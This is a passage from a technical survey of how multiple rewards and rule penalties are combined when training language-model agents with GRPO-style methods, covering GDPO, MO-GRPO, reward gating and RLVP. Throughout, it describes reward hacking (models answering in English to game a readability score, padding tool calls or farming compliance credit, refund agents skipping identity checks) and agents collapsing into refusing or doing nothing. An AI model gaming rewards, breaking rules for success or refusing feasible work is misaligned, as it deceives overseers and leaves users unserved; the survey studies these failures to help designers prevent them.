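| Rollout | Task reward | Penalty | Total | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, with a violation | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved cleanly | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.41 | +2 |
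| Failed cleanly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed, with a violation | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | −2 |

The totals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71. GRPO therefore gives an advantage of zero both to the rollout that paid the right refund without verifying the customer and to the one that followed every rule but failed, though a designer may well think the first is much worse.

The last column shows the sums after normalising each reward within the group. The task rewards become +1, +1, −1 and −1, the penalties become −1, +1, +1 and −1, and the sums are 0, 2, 0 and −2. The tie remains because each reward splits this group in half, so a success still adds exactly as much as a violation takes away. Normalising puts the rewards on a common scale, but it doesn't determine how much weight a violation should have relative to a success.

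Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRLa* that the loss of information under GRPO is general. If the other rollouts in the group stay the same, a rollout's advantage depends only on its total reward, not on which rewards made it up. Separate normalisation lacks this property, so it can break ties in other groups, though not necessarily in the direction the designer wants.

### Normalising each reward separately

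Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed separate normalisation as a replacement for GRPO in January 2026. The name stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. For each request, the method normalises every reward $r_k$ within the group of rollouts. It then multiplies the results by weights $w_k$ and adds them up. Finally, it normalises these sums across the whole batch of requests:

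$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}, \qquad S^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}, \qquad \hat A^{(j)} = \frac{S^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(S) + \epsilon}.$$

Here $j$ numbers the rollouts and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The batch step keeps the updates from growing as the designer adds rewards. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without it, and *C-MORAL* (2026), which applies the method to molecule design, also reports that the step is important for stability.

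If a batch contained only the four rollouts above, the batch step would divide 0, 2, 0 and −2 by their standard deviation and return exactly GRPO's advantages. The method differs from GRPO only when the batch mixes different groups or the rewards within a group have different spreads.

GRPO can give the same advantages to groups with different reward totals. Liu and colleagues show this with two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the rollouts' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71, using the standard deviation that divides by $G-1$. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages. They argue that a rollout which earns both rewards should produce a stronger update than one which earns only one. Normalising each reward separately has this effect. Before the batch step, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41.

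Liu and colleagues also give an example that doesn't work. Three rollouts each have a total reward of 1, two from one reward and the third from the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they expect their method to give non-zero values. But one reward is 1 exactly where the other is 0, so with equal weights the normalised values cancel and every advantage is still zero, the same kind of tie as in the refund example.

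Their tool-calling experiments used Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The format reward was 1 if the output had all the required fields in the right order. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched the expected calls. The table gives results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use, averaged over five training runs.

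| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

The gains are modest, and smaller for the larger model. They come mostly from tasks that need little interaction. On the multi-turn part of the benchmark, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose only from 2.04% to 2.50%, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that work over many steps.

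The 0% is probably due to the rewards' different scales. The correctness reward spans six points and the format reward only one. When all four rollouts for a question tie on correctness, dividing by the standard deviation turns even a small difference in format into a full-sized update. Without that division, the update stays small, and updates from differences in correctness outweigh it. If this is right, part of GDPO's advantage comes from giving the format reward more influence rather than from preserving finer distinctions between totals.

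Two other experiments support separate normalisation. *Two is better than one* (2026) changed only the normalisation when training a 1.5B model. Accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalisation, but peaked early and drifted down without it. Ye and colleagues trained a 3B model to caption images, with rewards for precision, coverage and language quality. On a measure of correctness and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training and 52.0 after training with separate normalisation. When they summed the rewards first, it scored 38.0, lower than before training.

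By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training runs, reports that none of its four variants of GDPO beat a baseline that made the smaller rewards conditional on correctness. This is weak evidence against the method, because one of the runs ran out of memory and another was unstable. Still, the book's explanation for the plain version's result is plausible, namely that normalising all five rewards equally diluted the signal from correctness. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, similarly criticises GDPO for treating safety as just one of five normalised rewards. It adds that GDPO assigns one advantage to the whole rollout and so cannot identify which turns helped or hurt.

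### When one reward varies more than the others

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already proposed normalising each reward within the group, without the batch step. Their concern was that GRPO favours whichever reward varies most. For large groups and rewards that are uncorrelated with each other, they show that the correlation between a reward $R_i$ and the GRPO advantage is

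$$\mathrm{corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of $R_i$ and $\sigma$ that of the total. In one of their simulations, the two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The formula gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the update almost ignores the reward with less variation. With separate normalisation, each of $K$ uncorrelated rewards has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards. With five rewards this falls to 0.45, and correctness then accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the advantage. This is the dilution that *What Broke & Why* describes.

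Their translation experiments show what can happen when one reward dominates. They trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more, and it wrongly went up when the text contained few or no Japanese characters. Under GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to answer in English. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a judge model preferred its output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. With separate normalisation, readability was 0.69 and accuracy 0.66, and the judge preferred the trained model's output 68.8% of the time.

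Normalising left the flaw in the readability score but limited how much the model could gain by sacrificing accuracy to exploit it. In a similar experiment on translation into Chinese, Ichihara and colleagues also tried repairing the score directly by adding a large penalty whenever a language detector did not recognise the output as Chinese.

| Training of the Llama model | Non-Chinese output, original reward | Non-Chinese output, added penalty | Judge prefers it to the untrained model, original reward | Judge prefers it, added penalty |
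|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

Once the designer can reliably detect the exploit, penalising it removes nearly all of the difference between the two methods. Separate normalisation is therefore most useful against undiscovered flaws, provided that exploiting them lowers another reward.

Balancing rewards can also mean that a model learns very little. In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues used two conflicting rewards, a general quality score and closeness to a target length. MO-GRPO barely changed a Qwen model's scores, which went from 5.55 to 5.51 for quality and from 0.42 to 0.44 for length. GRPO raised quality to 5.81 but lowered the length score to 0.36. Ichihara and colleagues consider the small change the right result when both rewards matter, but a designer who cared mainly about quality would prefer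 the GRPO result.

Normalising rewards separately is also a problem when a reward varies little because it contains little information. Ichihara and colleagues give an example with three outputs, which one reward scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and the other scores 0.15, 0.13 and 0.05. GRPO favours the last output, with advantages of −1.26, 0.07 and 1.19 (the paper prints slightly different figures, but the order is the same). With separate normalisation, the advantages are about −0.30, 0.46 and −0.16, so the middle output becomes the best. This is sensible if the 0.08 gap between the last two outputs on the second reward is meaningful. If the gap is only noise in a judge's scores, normalising has made that noise outweigh a much clearer signal.

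*RAGEN-2* (2026) analyses this problem for a single reward and proves that dividing by the standard deviation makes the unavoidable error in the estimated update grow in inverse proportion to the reward's variance. Separate normalisation repeats this division for every reward. If the checker raises one false alarm in a group of 16 honest rollouts from the refund agent, the normalised penalty for that rollout is −3.87, the same as if the agent had broken the rule.

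### Setting the price of a violation

Ichihara and colleagues prove that rescaling a reward does not change how MO-GRPO ranks outputs. They present this as a benefit, since designers often combine reward models with arbitrary scales. The drawback is that the size of a penalty has no effect. If the checker only returns yes or no, penalties of 1 and 100 give the same normalised values, because the 100 multiplies both the deviation from the mean and the standard deviation.

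Severity therefore has to be expressed through the weight, which the trainer applies after normalising. With a weight of 2 on the penalty, the four rollouts at the start of this section would have advantages of −1, 3, 1 and −3 before the batch step, and the rollout that failed without breaking the rule would rank above the one that succeeded but broke it.

A single penalty with several levels doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a small breach and 5 for a serious one. If a group of four rollouts contains only one breach, and it is small, the offending rollout gets −1.73 after normalisation and the others get +0.58. The values are the same if the breach is serious. The designer can avoid this by giving serious violations a separate reward term with a larger weight. Plain GRPO has the same weakness whenever all the rollouts in a group get the same task reward, because only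 the penalty then varies.

How much a violation counts relative to a success varies between groups, even when the weights are fixed. A normalised yes/no reward has a larger effect when one of its outcomes is rare, so the balance depends on how often the agent succeeds and how often it breaks the rule in each group. The next table compares two invented groups of eight rollouts, again with a reward of 1 for success, a penalty of 1 for a violation and equal weights.

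| Group | Method | Successful violation | Clean failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four successes, one of them with the only violation | GRPO | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Four successes, one of them with the only violation | Separate normalisation | −1.65 | −0.62 |
| One success, with one of four violations | GRPO | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| One success, with one of four violations | Separate normalisation | +1.65 | +0.62 |

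Separate normalisation breaks the tie in favour of the clean failure on the easier request, but in favour of the violation on the harder one, where the only success came from breaking the rule. It therefore gives rule-breaking the greatest advantage where an agent is least likely to succeed without it.

A large enough weight on the penalty prevents this. In a group of $G$ rollouts, a success can raise the normalised task reward by at most $G/\sqrt{G-1}$ compared with a failure, and a violation lowers the normalised penalty term by at least 2 compared with clean behaviour. A clean failure therefore always ranks above a successful violation if the weight on the penalty is greater than

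$$\frac{G}{2\sqrt{G-1}}$$

times the weight on the task reward. This is about 1.5 for groups of 8, 2.1 for groups of 16 and 4.0 for groups of 64. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how to give permission priority over an agent's other goals, states the general principle: a fixed penalty can guarantee a permitted choice when the competing values are bounded, but not when they can vary without limit.

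This guarantee covers only the ranking within a group that contains both clean rollouts and violations. If every rollout breaks the rule, subtracting the mean removes the penalty, whatever its weight. A high weight may also lead the update to encourage rollouts that follow the rule but fail the task, which brings back the risk that the agent learns to do nothing.

*CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a normalisation that accounts for correlations between rewards. When combined with GDPO's batch step, it multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so it changes the size of the update but not the ranking of rollouts. It also cannot set how much a violation counts relative to the task reward.

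Ichihara and Jinnai (2025), in *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*, let the weights change during training. Their method, AW-GRPO, measures how fast each reward has been rising over recent steps. It lowers the weight of rewards that are rising quickly and raises the weight of those that are falling:

$$w_k \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha_k\, e^{-\eta s_k},\, w_{\min},\, w_{\max}\big), \qquad \alpha_k \leftarrow \frac{w_k}{\sum_m w_m}.$$

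Here $\alpha_k$ is the current weight, $s_k$ is the recent slope of the reward, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights respond. Constrained methods instead adjust the penalty according to how many violations the checker reports.

The test of AW-GRPO used advertising copy. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote five texts for each prompt, and the adjustable rewards measured similarity to an expert's text and variety among the five. Four checkers also tested for length, matching brackets and other format rules. The table shows the number of violations in 2,500 texts, averaged over three runs.

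| Training | Length violations | Bracket violations |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with checkers | 50 | 2 |
| AW-GRPO without checkers | 153 | 13 |
| AW-GRPO with checkers | 34 | 0 |

The model trained with GRPO but without the checkers is missing because it never produced the required five texts. Ichihara and Jinnai attribute this failure to reward hacking, since the variety reward was an average over however many texts the model wrote.

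Adding the checkers to AW-GRPO prevented 119 length violations, and changing the weighting method prevented another 16. That second difference is just significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. When a strict rule about including keywords was added, the two methods had almost the same number of length violations, 75 for GRPO and 72 for AW-GRPO. In this experiment at least, checking the rule directly prevented far more length violations than changing the weighting method did.

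Applying this weighting scheme unchanged to a safety penalty would also be unwise. If the agent quickly learned to obey, the scheme would lower the weight on obedience because that reward was rising fast.

### Paying one reward only when another is earned

Liu and colleagues found that changing the weights on rewards can have little effect when one reward is much easier to earn than another. They trained a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another for keeping the response under 4,000 tokens. The length reward is easy to earn because a model can always write less. In similar runs with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped.

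Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length answers on AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not consistently in the expected direction. The model clearly started to write longer answers only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

They then replaced the length reward with a gated version, which gave 1 only if the response was both short enough and correct, so a short wrong answer now earned nothing.

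| Training | Length reward | AIME accuracy | Over-length answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Ungated | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Ungated | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the gate turned a small loss of accuracy into a small gain, but it also led to more long answers. This makes sense, because wrong answers no longer earn a reward for being short. The gate also made the weights more useful, since lowering the weight on the gated reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-length answers and so let the designer choose a compromise.

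The 4.6-point accuracy gain on the 2024 AIME should be read with some caution. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain corresponds to fewer than one and a half of them, although the model answered each one 16 times. On the four other mathematics benchmarks, adding the gate to GDPO changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. The results are encouraging, but the gain on AIME was unusually large.

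Their coding experiment combined the share of tests passed, a gated length reward, and an easy, ungated reward of 1 for any program that ran without crashing. With GDPO, adding the ungated reward cut the rate of crashes and compilation errors on one benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed fell slightly on all four benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Some loss of this kind is unsurprising, because a program that runs but gives the wrong answer still receives the full ungated reward.

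Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used a gate to train a model that calls tools. Their model compares two long answers to a question, searches Wikipedia or scientific papers for evidence, and chooses the better answer. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \mathrm{sign}(R_{\text{EM}})\cdot\lambda\cdot R_{\text{tool}},$$

where $R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{tool}}$ gives credit for selecting a suitable tool. The sign function is the gate, because it removes the credit for tool use when the final choice is wrong. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5.

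Hu and colleagues trained three other versions. With only the reward for the final choice, the model stopped searching, answered directly and performed noticeably worse. When they restored the tool reward but removed the gate, the model searched excessively in both training and evaluation. They call this reward hacking, since the model could earn credit for using the right tool even when its judgement was wrong. In the third version they kept the gate and doubled $\lambda$, which made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. As in the length experiment, making the easy reward depend on the hard one mattered more than the easy reward's exact weight.

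Even with a gate like this, a successful rollout can include useless tool calls made only to earn the reward, as happened with the zoom bonus that Kim and colleagues tested. The tool reward in *OPENREWARD* at least depends on which tool the model chooses.

The condition can also be too easy to satisfy. Ye and colleagues gave their language-quality reward only when a caption's length was within set limits relative to a reference caption. With an upper limit of three times the reference length and no lower limit, the model avoided mistakes by writing very short captions, and its score for correctness and completeness fell to 39.4, below the untrained model's 43.3. Adding a lower limit of half the reference length raised the score to 54.0, but the captions became almost four times as long and did worse in direct comparisons with other models' captions. Reducing the upper limit to twice the reference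 length lowered the score to 52.0 but gave much better results in those comparisons.

### Gates for rules

In the mathematics and search examples, the smaller reward depends on success. If rule penalties followed the same pattern, the agent would be penalised only when it solved the task, and violations in failed rollouts would go unpenalised. It is usually better to do the reverse and give the agent the task reward only if it obeyed the rules. The table shows both arrangements for the four invented rollouts, with a penalty of 0.5.

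| Rollout | Plain sum | Penalty only on successes | Task reward only if clean | Task reward only if clean, penalty on every violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, with a violation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Solved cleanly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed cleanly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed, with a violation | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

If the penalty applies only to successes, an agent can try a forbidden shortcut without being penalised when it fails, and can still gain overall when it succeeds. Making the task reward depend on compliance removes the gain from a successful violation, regardless of the size of the penalty. However, this gate alone gives a failed violation the same reward as a failure without a violation. Keeping a penalty outside the gate, as in the last column, makes the reward for a failed violation lower.

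The checker's errors still matter with a gate. In the refund example from the previous section, honest work succeeds 60% of the time and the shortcut 85%, while the checker fires on 20% of honest rollouts and 40% of shortcuts. If its errors are independent of success, the average reward under the gate is $0.60 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ for honest work and $0.85 \times 0.6 = 0.51$ for the shortcut, so the shortcut still earns slightly more. Adding a penalty between 0.15 and 2.4 to the gate makes honest work the best option. Without the gate, the penalty has to be between 1.25 and 3.

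The gate therefore allows a much smaller penalty. It also never makes honest work worth less than doing nothing, because it removes a reward rather than imposing a loss. But if the checker is too weak, for example if it catches only a quarter of the shortcuts, no penalty makes honest work the best option, even with the gate.

The designer also has to examine every combination of outcomes. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) trains a chat model to write down a plan for handling a request safely and then to answer accordingly. The main part of the reward depends on both:

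| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Well formed but wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

The gate is meant to stop the model from earning a large reward for a safe answer that does not follow from a correct plan. But once the model has written a wrong plan, the gated reward is higher for an unsafe answer than for a safe one. It is also higher for a malformed plan than for a wrong one. *AUDITPLAN* adds separate rewards for safety, planning and format, which may well outweigh these incentives, but the gated reward would be risky by itself.

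When an agent acts over many steps, the gate should apply to the reward for the whole rollout. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* shows that a gate which multiplies the value of a single decision can fail once later rewards count. If the refund agent loses only the reward for the step where it skips verification, it may still gain overall from the later steps that skipping makes possible.

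The main drawback of a gate is that fewer rollouts receive a reward. Suppose the agent solves a hard request in 10% of its attempts, and half of all attempts are clean, whether or not they succeed. Without the gate, a group of eight contains at least one rewarded success 57% of the time. With the gate, only clean successes are rewarded, so the figure falls to 34%. Groups without a rewarded success provide no task signal. A penalty outside the gate can still distinguish violations from clean failures in those groups, but on its own it pushes the agent towards the inaction trap.

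The batch step in GDPO does not restore the missing signal. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) calculates that, with a single reward, if only $M$ of the $B$ groups in a batch contain any variation, the step multiplies the advantages in those informative groups by $\sqrt{B/M}$ and leaves the rest at zero. When the gated task reward is the only reward and 34% of the groups are informative, the factor is about 1.7. Each update then depends more heavily on a few successful rollouts, so a violation that the checker missed in one of them does more damage.

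## Penalising forbidden actions while rewarding the outcome

A penalty can apply to a single action instead of a whole rollout. In July 2026, Li and Shi proposed RLVP, a training method with the motto "penalize the path, reward the outcome". A rule engine checks every action the agent takes, and the penalty falls only on the forbidden ones. The task reward still covers the whole rollout.

### Why the task reward is not enough

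Li and Shi consider agents that make phone calls on someone's behalf. Such an agent should not call outside business hours or keep calling a person who never picks up, but breaking these rules doesn't necessarily affect whether the call achieves its purpose. Li and Shi call such rules outcome-neutral. The task reward is the same whether or not the agent obeys them, so training on that reward alone cannot teach the agent to follow them.

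They also count authentication among these rules and note that breaking such rules often makes an agent look more successful. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to outweigh that gain, as in the calculation for the refund agent.

Li and Shi also claim that software can usually recognise a bad action more easily than it can recognise progress. A program can check in the log whether an identity call came before a refund. It is much harder to write a program that detects whether a half-finished conversation is going well. They conclude that developers should put most of their checking effort into penalties.

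This seems right for customer service and most open-ended computer work, but it is not true of every task. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses programs that solve a puzzle from any position the agent reaches, such as a search algorithm for the box-pushing game Sokoban and a constraint solver for Sudoku. The solver lists the best moves, so the trainer can reward a good action as reliably as it can punish a bad one. Li and Shi found something similar in theorem proving, where the proof checker Lean reports how many goals remain. Rewarding each drop in that number brought a 4-billion-parameter model to 90% success in 4.4 training iterations on average, compared with 7.0 on the task reward alone.

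Checking progress also doesn't help if the agent never makes any. In software repair, the obvious measure is the share of failing tests that the agent fixes. Li and Shi ran a 30-billion-parameter model 156 times on problems with several failing tests, and it never fixed any of those tests.

The last step of the argument is that a penalty can guide training even when every rollout fails. GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If a share $p$ of the rollouts succeed, and a share $v$ incur a penalty of $\lambda$, the variances of the two signals are

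$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{task reward}) = p(1-p), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{penalty}) = \lambda^2\, v(1-v).$$

The first is zero when all rollouts fail or all succeed. The second does not depend on $p$ at all. Here are four invented attempts by the refund agent at a request it cannot yet handle:

| Rollout | Task reward | Advantage from task reward | Penalty | Advantage from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
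| Verifies, refunds the wrong item | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Verifies, refuses a refund the shop owes | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Skips verification, refunds the wrong item | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Skips verification, refunds the wrong amount | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The agent learns to verify customers, but it learns nothing about which refund was correct. *PGPO* (2026) notes this limit for a related penalty, on actions that the environment rejects. When a rollout fails, that penalty doesn't favour the better of two valid actions. Its signal also nearly disappeared as the agents learned to avoid invalid actions, which fell to 0.04% in one environment and 0.13% in the other over the last 30 training steps.

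The penalty's variance is also zero when every rollout in a group breaks the rule. If an agent skips verification in 95% of rollouts, all eight rollouts in a group of eight will skip it about two thirds of the time. Li and Shi report that training on the outcome alone produced agents that broke a constraint in nearly every episode. It would therefore be sensible to introduce the penalty before the agent breaks the rule in almost every rollout.

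### Putting the penalty on the action

RLVP assigns a penalty of $-\lambda$ to the tokens of a forbidden action and a credit of $+\beta$ to the tokens of an action that fulfils a rule. The trainer normalises these path rewards separately from the task reward, as in the methods of the previous section, and then uses both.

In the first group of four refund rollouts, two attempts succeeded, and one of those two skipped verification. Both successes had an advantage of +1 from the task reward. If the trainer normalises the penalties across the four rollouts and gives them a weight of 1, the unverified refund call gets −1.73 from the penalty and ends up at −0.73. The rest of that rollout, in which the agent found the right order and worked out the right amount, keeps its +1. Training can therefore discourage skipping the check without discouraging the good work around it. With a penalty weight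 below about 0.58, however, the forbidden call would still have a positive advantage overall.

Li and Shi tested this placement on invented four-stage file-handling tasks. Combining the same rule rewards into one total for the whole rollout doubled the number of episodes the agent needed to reach the success threshold.

Others also penalise individual steps. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for passing the task's tests and a penalty of 0.05 on the tokens of any step whose tool call caused an error. The small penalty is probably wise because a failed command can still give a coding agent useful information.

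*My FAULT* (2026) penalises steps that the model itself diagnoses as faulty. With these penalties, correctly formatted actions that did nothing fell from 3.0% to 1.7% of steps, while under GRPO from the same starting model they rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. The comparison uses one training run per method, and according to the paper, the trends do not establish what caused the change.

### Four design rules

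Li and Shi give four rules for penalties, including that the penalised action should be verifiable and outcome-neutral. A signal about the agent's path is useful only if it can differ between attempts that earn the same task reward, so a penalty that only tracks the outcome adds nothing.

The trainer should also keep the task reward, because a penalty alone leads to the inaction trap.

Each penalty should come with a credit for the corresponding compliant action. A penalty makes one action less likely but doesn't show the agent which of the many alternatives is right, whereas the credit makes the compliant one more likely. When Li and Shi removed the credit, the agent learned to comply more slowly and less stably.

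Finally, the agent must be able to reach the compliant action, and the target must be hard to game. Li and Shi tested reachability with a protected file that the agent could change only after reading an access-control file and requesting permission. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its prompt, so it never received the reward for reading it. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended with a success rate of zero. After one scripted demonstration, the agent solved all the held-out tasks.

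Li and Shi want a deterministic rule to decide what counts as a violation, to avoid gaming. In a customer-service simulation with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they compared such a rule with a critic, which was a copy of the model judging its own actions. The critic found every violation, and 94% of its reports were correct. But agents trained on its reports averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed a task. Agents trained with the rule averaged 0.38 violations per episode and completed 33% of tasks.

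Li and Shi call the rule decisive on all three seeds (training runs repeated with different random choices). But they report a success rate of 0.33 ± 0.47 for it, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would produce. They attribute the rule's failure to the critic's false alarms, because a frozen copy of the critic did just as badly as one that changed during training. That comparison rules out changes in the critic as the cause, but it does not by itself show that the false alarms were responsible.

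### Fewer violations, but few successes

In simulated administration and service tasks, RLVP reached high success with almost no violations. TerminalBench was the more realistic test, where an agent solves tasks by typing commands in a terminal. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with five seeds for each method.

| Measure | RLVP | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
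| Success rate | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The drop in violations is large, and the agent did not achieve it by doing nothing. Li and Shi describe the success rates as equal. They may be, but RLVP's measured rate is a fifth lower, and with success this rare, a real loss could easily go undetected with five seeds. The result also does not show what happens when an agent can finish most tasks and has more to gain from breaking a rule. Li and Shi expect the benefit to persist in stronger models but acknowledge that they have not tested this.

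There are other reasons for caution. Live phone agents motivated the method, but Li and Shi did not train one. The first author's company, Pine AI, sells an assistant that makes phone calls of this kind. A coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' spoken direction. The paper gives two different seed counts for one figure. However, Li and Shi are frank about results that did not hold up. An early theorem-proving run suggested a 2.4-fold speed-up, but the effect changed sign when they repeated the same configuration.

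The rules were mostly hand-written, but on the file-handling jobs Li and Shi found that three general rules worked almost as well. These were based on error codes and on labels for whether each tool observes, changes or verifies something.

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises the agent whenever an action returns an observation the agent has already seen, which requires no rules. If every action with an unmet precondition returns the same error message and leaves the environment unchanged, this penalty discourages all such actions after the first. But it can only teach preconditions that the environment enforces. A refund tool that pays out without an identity check returns no error, so the agent would never learn to check identities.

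### When penalties lead to inaction

Li and Shi isolated the inaction trap in theorem proving, using Qwen3-30B and three seeds for each of five reward designs. One design penalised every proof step that Lean rejected and gave no reward for success, and it ended with essentially zero success on every seed. When a credit was added to the penalty, two runs failed and one reached perfect success. The three designs without any penalty avoided the trap on every seed.

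The penalty-only result supports the rule about keeping the task reward, but it is an extreme test because an agent with nothing to gain has no reason to try. The runs with a credit are more worrying for a designer, because the penalty discouraged rejected steps, which the agent needed as a natural part of searching for a proof, and the credit usually did not offset this effect.

The airline tasks in τ-bench were harder for the method. Li and Shi first applied general rules of good practice, such as confirming before making a risky call, and the agent stopped making risky calls altogether within a few iterations. Rules taken from the airline's own policy did not have this effect, but on average they did no better than the task reward. With one set of these rules, the training reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 over 20 iterations, compared with 0.09 to 0.50 without them.

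Li and Shi conclude that penalties help when following the rule contributes to the outcome, and do harm when the rule is unrelated to it. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to penalise outcome-neutral actions. The decisive factor may be how often the agent already succeeds. An agent that rarely earns the task reward loses little by avoiding every risky tool, whether or not the rule is outcome-neutral. The experiments do not separate these explanations, and the difference matters for rules such as identity checks in a refund agent.

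Keeping the task reward is not always enough to prevent inaction. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained models to answer factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Under this reward, a model that knows its chance $q$ of being right should answer whenever

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

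which is 80% for a penalty of 4. Their training mixture contained enough hard questions that answering everything lost reward on average.

On 500 questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps on all three seeds. When forced to respond, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the probability no longer collapsed.

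They attribute this to the model using the same parameters to decide whether to answer each question, so losses on hard questions make it more likely to refuse all questions. Once the model almost always refuses, it produces too few answers to learn that some would be right. The term normally used to keep a model close to its original behaviour fades at the same rate, so it does not pull the model back. In a single training run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

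These models used no tools, could refuse with a single token, and were penalised for wrong answers rather than rule violations, so an agent may behave differently. But an agent faces a similar risk of learning to give up if many of its training requests are too hard for it. A rising average reward would not reveal this, because the average climbs from a negative value towards zero as the agent gives up. The trainer should therefore also track how many feasible requests the agent attempts.

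*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that does not trade violations against reward. It estimates the two separately, keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the most rewarding of those. A higher reward therefore can't justify an action with more expected violations. But if refusing a customer carries no risk of a violation and an honest refund carries a tiny one, the agent would always refuse. Ranking rules above reward protects against rule-breaking for reward, but it makes the agent more prone to avoid violations by doing nothing, unless refusing a legitimate request also counts as a violation.

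### Whether the agent can farm the compliance credit

RLVP's credit for compliant actions gives an agent an incentive to create obligations just to fulfil them. In the file-handling jobs, the agent earned credit for fulfilling a pending obligation, such as testing a change it had just made. Repeating the test would earn nothing more, but a coding agent could make and test one trivial edit after another. Similarly, a refund agent could split one refund into five to earn credit for five identity checks.

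Some of Li and Shi's results look a little like this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to repair software, giving it credit for running tests and making edits that a program could verify. The model solved essentially no problems, but its productive actions rose to 6.5 and 11.4 per episode on the two seeds, against about 1.5 with the task reward alone, and its test runs rose to 7.6 and 12.9. Li and Shi interpret this as better engineering discipline, though they concede that the credit directly produced part of the increase. They also note that penalised behaviour, such as repeating failed commands, became rarer. This gives their interpretation some support, but an agent pursuing the credit for its own sake would also have reason to avoid penalties. Without a separate judgement of whether the tests were useful, the counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The same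 doubt applies to the rise in productive actions on TerminalBench, where success did not improve.

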